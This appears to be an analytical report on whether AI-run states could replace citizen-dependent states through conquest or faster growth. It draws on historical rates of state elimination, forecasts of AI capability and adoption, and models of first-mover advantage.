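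No figure shows how much of this change came from conquest. Wimmer and Min cite Diehl and Goertz's finding that only a quarter of territorial changes between 1816 and 1980 involved any violence, and Strang's finding that 26 sovereign states had disappeared since 1415, very few of them because of war. Both figures cover more than the rise of the nation-state, and a peaceful handover may follow years of fighting or an empire's defeat elsewhere. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that victorious nation-states imposed most of the change.

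Calculations based on elimination rates miss part of how the mix of state forms changes, because they assume that new states adopt the existing forms in their existing proportions. When the Soviet Union broke up, fifteen states replaced one empire, and nearly all of them were organised as nation-states. A few eliminations can therefore change the mix a great deal if each one produces many new states of the same form. The shift from empires to nation-states still took most of two centuries worldwide, although a single wave of new states could change a region within a few years. AI-run states could spread in the same way only if large human-run states broke up and most of their successors chose to rely on AI.

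### Four cases of rapid elimination

States have sometimes disappeared much faster than any of these averages. The figures for German and African polities are approximate, because historians differ on which ones to count.

| Case | Years | Polities eliminated | Build-up | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin's conquest of its rivals in China | 230–221 BC | 6 of the 7 major states | About 130 years of reform and expansion | Qin fell by 206 BC, but the Han dynasty reunited China in 202 BC |
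| Abolition of German territories | 1803–1806 | About 260 of 300 | About ten years of war with France | Yes, almost none returned |
| Partition of Africa | About 1880–1914 | Perhaps 10,000, most of them very small, merged into about 40 colonies | Centuries of coastal trade and decades of growing military advantage | Most colonies were independent by 1975, but few of the old polities returned |
| Axis conquests in Europe | March 1938–May 1941 | 12 of about 29 states | About five years of German rearmament | No, all 12 returned after the war |

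Qin, a kingdom in the west of China, eliminated its six main rivals in ten years. But its advantage went back to the reforms of the minister Shang Yang, which began in the 350s BC. He rewarded soldiers for success in battle, weakened the hereditary nobility and brought farming households under direct state control. It had also taken about five hundred years for China to go from well over a hundred polities in the eighth century BC to seven major states. That is a decline of roughly 0.5 per cent a year, close to the pace in Tilly's later figures for Europe.

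Qin's final wars did little to select among forms of state, because its rivals had also built large conscript armies and appointed officials to govern their provinces. Some had started before Qin did. The bureaucratic state had already spread through reform and copying by the time Qin destroyed its rivals. Qin collapsed within fifteen years of its victory. The Han emperors kept much of its administrative system, though they initially gave large regions to kings and took several generations to bring those regions under central control.

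Germany is the clearest example of fast selection by elimination. Prince-bishops and abbots governed many of the Holy Roman Empire's territories, and 51 cities answered only to the emperor. After French armies took the land west of the Rhine, the German princes who had lost territory there demanded compensation. In 1803 the empire's assembly gave them nearly all the church territories and 45 of the cities. More small territories lost their independence when the empire ended in 1806. By 1810 Germany had no church states left, and the Congress of Vienna, which redrew Europe's borders after Napoleon's defeat, restored none of them in 1815.

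Within a few years, Germany lost all its church states and nearly all its free cities, while many secular principalities survived and grew. The church states and free cities had long been militarily weak, but the empire's laws and the rivalry between Austria and Prussia had protected them. Once France had broken that protection, the larger German states easily absorbed them. The conditions for this developed over about ten years, so rapid elimination does not always require a long build-up.

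European powers had an exceptional military advantage in Africa. Quinine protected their troops against malaria, steamships carried them inland, and machine guns allowed small forces to defeat much larger ones. European powers formally controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths in 1914. The share of land under independent rule therefore shrank by about 5 per cent a year, some fifty times the rate at which recognised states have been permanently conquered. Ethiopia stayed independent after defeating an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with the help of imported rifles, and Liberia also survived.

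Strang's distinction between recognised and unrecognised polities also applies to Africa. European governments divided the continent among themselves by treaty and largely avoided fighting one another over it, but they denied most African rulers the protection that recognised states had. The empires that replaced those rulers did not last long. Most African colonies became independent between the 1950s and the 1970s, usually within colonial borders. A few older kingdoms, such as Morocco and Lesotho, regained statehood, but conquest eliminated most of them permanently.

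Germany and Italy overran twelve European states in just over three years, beginning with Austria and ending with Yugoslavia and Greece. Cederman and colleagues find that Europe's territorial concentration briefly reached a record of about 0.37 during the Second World War, then settled at 0.26 in the Cold War. The conquered states included democracies such as Norway and the Netherlands and authoritarian governments such as those of Austria and Greece. Setear's comparison of Belgium and Norway with Switzerland and Sweden suggests that geography probably mattered more than the type of government. The Allies' victory reversed the conquests, which might have changed Europe's forms of state for much longer if Germany had won.

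Elimination is usually slow, but these cases show that it can sort states within a few years if one side gains a very large military advantage or if weak states suddenly lose their protection. A ten-year transition would be long enough for either to happen. Whether AI could create such a military advantage is a separate question. The cases also give reason to doubt that a fast period needs a long build-up, since only Qin's conquest clearly depended on more than a century of preparation.

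### Why conquest has been rare since 1945

Conquest of entire recognised states has been very rare since the Second World War. North Vietnam's defeat of South Vietnam in 1975 is a clear exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

Fazal attributes the decline to a norm against conquest, a widely shared rule that states may not take over other states by force. She argues that the United States promoted and enforced this rule after 1945, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Kuwait's recovery fits this explanation, because Iraq had broken the rule and the United States was able and willing to act.

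Lemke tests the norm on developing countries alone in the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025). Recognised states in this group did not become less likely to die after 1945. Territorial contenders did become less likely to die, although a norm about relations between sovereign states should not protect them. Lemke concludes that earlier findings in favour of the norm depend on including developed countries. Relatively few developing countries were recognised before 1945, so there were few deaths from which the rate could fall, but his result is still hard to reconcile with a rule that protects all sovereign states equally. He also examines whether trade, international organisations or superpower support might have helped states survive longer.

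Nuclear weapons offer another explanation. A government has good reason not to conquer a country that could destroy its cities, or one whose ally could. This may help explain why the great powers have not fought another war like the Second World War. Nuclear deterrence fits Lemke's result better than a universal norm does, because nuclear weapons and formal American guarantees have been concentrated in the developed world. But most African states have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally committed to defending them, and their neighbours have rarely tried to conquer them. Britain's nuclear weapons also did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982.

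Nationalism may also have made conquest less attractive. A ruler in 1700 could often annex a province and leave its elites and customs in place, whereas a modern conqueror may face a population that sees foreign rule as illegitimate. Cederman and colleagues mention the norm against conquest and the movement for self-determination as possible reasons why Europe's territorial concentration fell. These explanations are hard to separate because decolonisation, nuclear weapons and American leadership all date from about the same time.

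Dan Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026) suggests that conquest has continued on a smaller scale. New Books Network's summary (2026) reports that he collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states often went to war to occupy large areas. Now they more often seize a small area quickly and hope the other side will not fight to recover it. Altman calls this a fait accompli, and he finds that miscalculated attempts have caused many of the wars since 1945.

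A general rule against taking territory should discourage small seizures as well as large ones. The persistence of small seizures suggests that governments also weigh the risk of a major war or outside intervention, which grows with the size of the seizure. This difference in scale matters for the survival of states, because a country that loses an island or a border district still exists and need not change its form of government.

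Recent events give some reason to think the norm is weakening. In a review of *Shifting Grounds*, Öztürk mentions the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Israel's incursion into Gaza in 2023 and the border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025. Öztürk adds that Donald Trump's statements about Greenland, Panama and Canada have cast doubt on existing borders. Those statements are directly relevant to Fazal's warning because she identifies the United States as the norm's main enforcer. Russia's invasion is the most serious of the wars here because it threatened the survival of a large recognised state. Cederman and colleagues, writing early in the war, noted that Russia was having difficulty gaining territory.

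None of these conflicts has yet eliminated a recognised state. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-run republic that no member of the United Nations recognised, ceased to exist after Azerbaijan attacked it in 2023. That fits Strang's long record, in which unrecognised polities were the ones at risk. It is therefore too early to infer from recent wars that recognised states are being eliminated at a higher rate. But the low rate since 1945 may depend more on outside protection than on the states' own strength, as the survival of Germany's church states did before 1803. The rate could rise quickly if that protection failed.

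## How long an AI transition could take

Step 2 of the argument from speed is that the AI transition will be short. Writers who disagree about this are often discussing different things. Some discuss how quickly the best AI systems improve, others how widely organisations use them, and very few how far states have rebuilt their armies, tax systems and administration around them. The transition ends only when AI does most of the work that state power depends on, so rapid progress in a laboratory is not enough to make it short.

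### What the best systems can do

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR timed experts on software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating success to task length. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

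Horizons have since grown faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is one doubling every four to five months. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites press reports that the best models in this update complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

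The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used before November. The human completion times are uncertain too, since METR had measured them for only 5 of 31 long tasks in its January revision.

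METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The people METR timed had little background on each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a new employee than by an experienced one. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a system that could do none of these tasks would be unlikely to replace a programmer. But much of the work of a ministry or general staff has no answer that a program could check.

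METR tested some work of that kind in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, its capabilities index. It finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models appeared that were trained to reason at length before answering. The best models without such training gained 6 points a year. The points have no natural meaning, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent reliability. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling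 about every four months, which roughly matches METR's recent figures.

Naam argues that both measures exaggerate what AI can do at work. From data published by Google and OpenAI, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from the benchmarks gives task lengths 41 times as large for Google and 33 times as large for OpenAI.

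A gap of that size is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, they would close it in about 20 months, and the events forecast from METR's chart would happen that much later. Naam thinks these horizons grow more slowly, because OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent reliability rose much less between June and October than the benchmarks implied. A persistent difference in growth rates would delay the forecast events much more than a fixed gap would.

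Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show rapid improvement from a lower base. In October, agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Part of the change may reflect which tasks researchers gave them. Performance also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

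### How widely organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. About 18 per cent said yes in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. If the ratio of users to non-users kept growing at that pace, 90 per cent of firms would use AI in about nine more years. Two surveys eight months apart are a weak basis for a projection. The figures also count a firm that drafts its advertisements with AI the same as one that has replaced half its staff with it.

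Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Firms may need time to reorganise before they profit, or they may be using agents for unimportant work.

Counting users exaggerates how much work AI does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but note that this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

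Even the heaviest users of AI still depend on people. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Yet OpenAI still describes people as central to the research. If AI has not taken over most of the work at OpenAI, it is unlikely to be close to doing so in a tax office.

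### How far states have reorganised

There is less evidence about states, and most of it concerns purchases and pilot projects. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI for 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These lists show that agencies are trying AI for more purposes, but they show little about how much work it does or whether an agency could manage without it.

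Armed forces are also buying AI quickly. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these could reach about 0.1% of the annual US defence budget. In December the department opened a generative AI platform to about three million military, civilian and contract staff. Its Replicator programme was meant to supply thousands of autonomous drones and other systems by August 2025, but by most accounts it had delivered only hundreds by then.

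War has pushed Ukraine to adopt AI faster in some tasks. Kateryna Bondar, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2025, reported that software that guides drones on their final approach raised the share reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The drones no longer needed an unbroken radio link to a pilot. People still chose most of the targets, and Ukraine still depended on very large numbers of soldiers. An army can therefore gain a good deal from AI long before it stops needing people.

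Taxation has changed least. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, even as electricity and computers spread. A large and lasting fall in that share would be good evidence that the economic part of the transition was well advanced. Until then, most governments still need their citizens as taxpayers, even if their ministries buy a lot of software.

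Kulveit and colleagues expect regulation to lag behind AI, which could lead firms to adopt it faster. Firms that employ people must follow rules on wages, safety and social security contributions that have few equivalents for AI systems. Slow government could also delay the reorganisation of the state itself, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have sometimes seized property and revoked rights within a few years.

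### Why forecasters disagree

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Global research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year because the number of researchers grows slowly. The cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, because developers are using more computing power, finding more efficient algorithms and getting more out of trained models. Once AI's contribution is comparable to people's, total research effort must grow much faster too.

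A simple example shows why the change would be abrupt. Suppose AI does 1 per cent of the world's research this year and its contribution grows tenfold each year, while human research grows by 5 per cent. After one year AI does about 9 per cent, which few people outside research would notice. After two years it does nearly half, and after three, total research is about eleven times the starting amount.

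The argument depends on AI being able to substitute for researchers across most of their work, which the benchmark results do not yet establish. Experiments also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in fields such as drug development than in mathematics or computer science.

They do not expect governments to keep up. They suggest that a tenfold acceleration of technology would be like giving the people of the past century the same inventions but letting them stay awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it had to give at least 15 days' notice. So even if a century of technology arrived in ten years, the transition could take states much longer, because ministries and courts would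 still have to decide what to hand over to AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described an even faster path in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and better than people at every cognitive task by the end of that year. Over the next two or three years they take over much of industry and defence. The group has since revised its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague, puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Naam says that in its recent updates the group still expects transformative progress fairly soon, but he calculates that the original scenario exaggerated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

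These forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work to see whether this was happening. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was about 80 per cent, and that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version.

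Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important part of the finding. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, so AI's contribution remains uncertain. Even if the finding is correct, one company's benchmark scores are rising nearly twice as fast as before, which is much less than the tenfold acceleration across technology that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The effect would reach that scale only if it kept growing and spread to fields that depend on physical experiments.

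Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and spreading those products through society. A breakthrough in methods does not remove the limits on the other two steps. People have to learn what a new product is good for, and organisations have to change their procedures. Where mistakes can kill people or take away their liberty, regulators and users also want evidence that a system is safe.

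Their historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and about 80 per cent in 1929, although commercial power stations had existed since the early 1880s. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

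Offices may not need thirty years to reorganise around AI, as factories did around electric motors, because AI systems might help with the redesign. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that developers can copy and retrain AI systems far faster than anyone can train new staff. A new company could start with AI in most jobs and win customers from firms that are still reorganising. States face fewer new competitors, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a slow transition is stronger for civil administration than for markets. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, but armed forces in wartime may accept risks that a hospital would not.

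The Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of AI experts in June 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, expected it in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could change state power considerably before meeting this demanding standard.

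### Start dates and lengths

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 does not establish how long the transition will take. If AGI arrives in 2028 and governments then need forty years to reorganise, the transition ends in 2068. If it arrives in 2050 and they need five, it ends in 2055. A later arrival might in practice mean a shorter transition, because by 2050 there would be more data centres and robots, and more officials used to working with AI.

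The start date also depends on what counts as a large effect on state power. Some people might already count Ukraine's drones, while others might wait until AI replaces a large part of an army or a tax base. Selection by elimination depends mainly on how many years the two forms of state compete. A late start gives governments more time to prepare, but it gives elimination more time to work only if states run mainly by AI already exist.

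Past technologies provide a rough check on the shortest forecasts. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, by about four years for each decade later they were invented.

The average includes many poor countries, and the most powerful states usually adopt earlier. It also measures when a country adopts a technology, while the AI transition requires AI to take over most of the work, which can take much longer. AI has an advantage over railways and power stations because much of the world already has the phones, computers and networks needed to use it. The historical record makes a worldwide transition within three years look very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one within ten years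 in a few leading states.

### The death rates that each length would require

The forecasts and precedents suggest testing transitions of three to fifty years. *AI 2027* describes roughly three years, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss ten, and factory electrification took about thirty. The upper end of fifty years is a little longer than the average lag in technology adoption that Comin and Hobijn found.

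Suppose A-states are run mainly by AI and B-states still depend on their citizens. By the formula for elimination, for A-states to go from 10 to 90 per cent of all states, the death rate of B-states must exceed that of A-states by about 4.4 divided by the number of years available. This gap can exceed 1 because it is a continuous rate, applied at each moment to the states still left. The table therefore also gives the share of B-states that would have to die each year if no A-state died.

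| Length of transition | Death-rate gap needed, per year | Share of B-states dying each year | Multiple of the modern death rate of 0.001 | Share dying each year if a new A-state replaces each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.46 | 77% | about 1,460 | 52% |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 36% | about 440 | 20% |
| 30 years | 0.15 | 14% | about 150 | 7% |
| 50 years | 0.09 | 8.4% | about 90 | 4% |

Even if the transition took fifty years, more than 8 per cent of the remaining B-states would have to be eliminated every year. A world of 195 states would start with about 20 A-states and 175 B-states. Without replacements, all but two of the B-states would have to disappear, leaving about 22 countries. If conquerors replaced each B-state they destroyed with an A-state, about 155 B-states would still have to disappear, or roughly three a year.

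If the transition started from a single A-state instead of 10 per cent, reaching 90 per cent in fifty years would require a gap of about 0.15, the same as in the thirty-year row.

States have died at such rates, but only briefly and within single regions. The German territories abolished after 1803 disappeared at a rate of roughly 0.67 a year. If that rate had continued and all the losses had been B-states, a transition would have taken about seven years. The rate during the Axis conquests in Europe reached about 0.17 a year, which would give a transition of 26 years under the same assumptions. For selection to produce a worldwide transition, a similar burst would have to spread across every continent, last longer and leave most of the states that had adopted AI intact.

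Using a different historical death rate narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The broadest register of states implies that about 1.4 per cent died each year after 1816. If only B-states died, and at that rate, A's share could rise from 50 to 67 per cent in fifty years. That would be a real change, but it assumes that today's states become as vulnerable as the polities that European empires absorbed. Even if a new A-state replaced every B-state that died, going from 10 to 90 per cent at that rate would take about 157 years, which is longer than any transition described in the forecasts here.

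People who expect AGI next year and people who expect decades of slow adoption can therefore agree that elimination at ordinary rates would be too slow to sort states during the transition. Their forecasts of its length range from three years to fifty, but even a fifty-year transition would require about 90 times the modern rate of elimination. The eighty-year transition that Kulveit and colleagues' argument could accommodate would still require about 55 times the modern rate, so stronger evidence for a slow transition would do little to make selection by elimination more plausible.

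## Unequal growth and first-mover advantage

Step 3 of the argument from speed is that nothing in the AI transition will speed up elimination enough to sort states in time. Even if that is true, states of one form could pull ahead of others by growing faster, without any state being eliminated. Step 3 would be false if one state gained a lead so large that it could eliminate its rivals at will.

Rendall points out that Waltz's theory covers survival but not reproduction, while biological fitness depends on both. The United States is the only clear case of a colony that became a great power, so a form of state gains influence mainly when states that have it grow or others copy it.

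Sweden and Prussia illustrate the difference between surviving and gaining influence. Sweden had three fairly peaceful centuries after it stopped competing as a great power. Prussia kept expanding and became the core of a Germany that twice tried and failed to dominate Europe and was then partitioned. Sweden was safer, but Prussia's way of organising a state influenced other countries far more.

Growth favours a form of state only if the form causes the growth. The United States and China lead in AI partly because they already had large economies. If they pull further ahead for that reason, their forms of state will gain influence whether or not those forms perform better than others.

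### Growth rates in place of death rates

The formula for elimination also works for growth. Suppose state A's output grows by a fraction g each year and everyone else's by h. The ratio of A's output to the rest of the world's is then multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + h) each year. If A grows by 30 per cent, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, and the others by 3 per cent, the ratio rises by 26 per cent a year. A state with a quarter of world output starts at a ratio of 1:3 and must triple it to reach half, which takes about five years. A state with 2 per cent starts at 1:49 and takes about 17 years. Growing from 10 to 90 per cent of world output takes 19 years, compared with 4,400 years by elimination at the modern death rate.

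No large country has ever outgrown the rest of the world nearly that fast. The table compares the hypothetical case with some real ones. The British and Chinese figures use the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output, and the European ones come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

| Who gained on whom | Yearly rise in the ratio | Years from 25% to 50% of world output | Years from 2% to 50% |
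|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on the rest of the world, 1700–1870 | 0.7% | about 150 | about 550 |
| The rest of the world on the European Union, 1980–2025 | 1.8% | 60 | about 215 |
| China on the rest of the world, 1978–2003 | 5% | 22 | 78 |
| Hypothetical: 30% growth against 3% | 26% | 4.7 | 17 |
| Hypothetical: 45% growth against 3% | 41% | 3.2 | 11 |

Britain's slow gain still changed the world, and incomes per head in rich and poor countries diverged at a similar pace. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* reports that British income per head rose from about five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today, also a gain of 0.7 per cent a year. Even that small gap is seven times the modern death rate of states, so unequal growth has long had more scope than elimination to change the weight of each form of state.

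Most economists' forecasts for AI fall far short of the hypothetical cases. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, usually over about ten years, and they range from 1 to 45 per cent. If the United States alone received a 45 per cent gain, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent. A 7 per cent gain, Goldman Sachs's estimate, would raise it to about 26 per cent. These forecasts assume AI can replace people in only part of their work. The exception is a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 per cent a year.

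Rapid unequal growth depends on AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work. Smaller differences in growth rates add up, but slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the US economy had grown by 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3 per cent, it would now be roughly the size of Germany's. Those growth rates imply a larger economy, about 36 per cent of its actual size. Even so, that gap would have taken seventy years to develop.

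### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the most detailed case that one country could pull ahead of all others. The essay first argues that once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn extra output directly into extra workers, which it cannot do today. Those workers produce more output, which can be turned into still more workers, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

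In the essay's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one country has twice the output of another and initially grows by 6 per cent a year, the smaller one initially grows by 3 per cent. After ten years the larger economy is 3.5 times the size of the smaller one, and after fifteen years it is 11 times the size. The lead widens even though both countries have the same technology and follow the same rule. The model predicts infinite output for the larger country in the seventeenth year, so it must stop being accurate before then.

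Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. A United States with 25 per cent of world output would face a bloc with 75 per cent, and the bloc would grow faster. In this model, a country therefore has to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else on its own.

Forethought thinks the leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. It says Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. This comparison is generous, because on Maddison's estimates that rise took Britain from 1500 to 1870. Repeating just Britain's gain after 1700, which took 170 years, would bring the United States to only about 53 per cent. An alliance has an easier task, since the United States and its allies already produce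 more than half.

Chips are a second obstacle. No country can make the most advanced ones alone, and the machines that print them come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The essay considers a complete break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, and argues that a leader might accept this because rapid growth would soon make up the loss. That would be true if the economy doubled every few weeks, but at 30 per cent growth a year, recovery would take more than four years, which is a long time for any government to defend such a policy.

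Energy could also hold a leader back. A state's economy would have to grow about 80-fold to go from 2 per cent of world output to half in 17 years. It would need power stations and factories to match, unless it learned to produce far more with the same energy. Waste heat sets a final, though distant, limit on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants generating half as much power as the sunlight that reaches the planet would warm it by tens of degrees.

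Forethought takes the copying and theft of technology most seriously. A leader that wanted to stop followers from catching up would have to forbid its own companies to make profitable sales abroad. For example, US firms would want to sell the services of their AI systems to German manufacturers, and those systems would show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. It thinks the most likely version is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips. This analysis leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force.

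A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* goes further and thinks even a small nation could do so with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, as long as nobody attacked or embargoed it. The commenter expects leaks to stop once AI systems do the sensitive work, since no human employees would know the secrets.

The essay's own figures for a single company make this look doubtful. It estimates the world's stock of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings, at about $400 trillion. An actor that started with $1 trillion would have to double its stock almost nine times to match that. If robots and factories doubled every month, this would take about nine months. Forethought originally expected them to double about once a year soon after AI matches human abilities, so this would take nearly nine years even if no one else's stock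 grew. It later gave more weight to faster doubling because it thought AI might improve greatly before anyone built most of the factories.

### What a lead is worth

A leader's first-mover advantage in a technology is the difference between a late adopter's position after many years of using the technology and the position that state would have had if it had adopted at the same time as the leader.

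In the earlier example, Arden grows by 10 per cent a year and Boral by 2 per cent until Boral installs the same AI systems three years later. By then Arden is 25 per cent ahead. If Boral then grows by 12 per cent a year, because it can copy what Arden had to discover, it catches up after about 13 years. But if Arden has bought up the chips that Boral needs to grow so quickly, part of the gap will remain.

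MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways a leader could make a temporary lead permanent. It could secure rare minerals, chip materials or the best sites for generating power before others saw their value. It could also file patents on an enormous scale or write international rules in its own favor. The largest gains would be in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. They compare this to Russia, which used better military technology to grow from a regional kingdom into an empire and still owes much of its power to the land it took.

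A lead of a given number of months produces a larger gap in capability when the technology is improving faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of two rival national AI programmes, measures a lead as "catch-up time", or how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader's systems 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival's. With a six-month lead, they are 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do. They are 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month.

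| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | about 17 million |

A lead that hardly matters today could become enormous if progress sped up, even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a November 2025 Microsoft report in which seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. An 11-month lag is a factor of about 7 at one doubling every four months, but about 2,000 at one doubling a month.

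A state whose AI can finish tasks 2.8 times as long is not 2.8 times as powerful, because power also depends on factories, fuel, weapons and trained people. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent improvement in AI capability adds 0.3 per cent to a state's power. A capability ratio of 2.8 then gives a power ratio of about 1.4, and a capability ratio of 64 gives about 3.5. As AI takes over more of the work, the 0.3 would rise and the power ratio would move closer to the capability ratio.

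In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect national power to depend on how many AI chips a country has, because chips determine how many copies of a system it can run. A follower with a slightly worse model and ten times as many chips might get more work done than the leader. The leader also has to put its systems to use before the follower catches up. That could be hard with a six-month lead, because most ministries take longer than that to buy software.

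Sometimes, though, a small difference in capability could produce a large difference in power. For example, a modest lead might decide a war if one side's systems were just good enough to find submarines that the other side's systems could not quite hide.

### The case for a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. A state with such a lead could quickly eliminate other states if it wanted to, so step 3 would fail.

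In the usual scenario, a decisive lead comes from AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that matches the best human researchers, works 100 times as fast and runs as 10,000 copies. They don't assume progress would speed up in proportion, but even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of AI development into one year.

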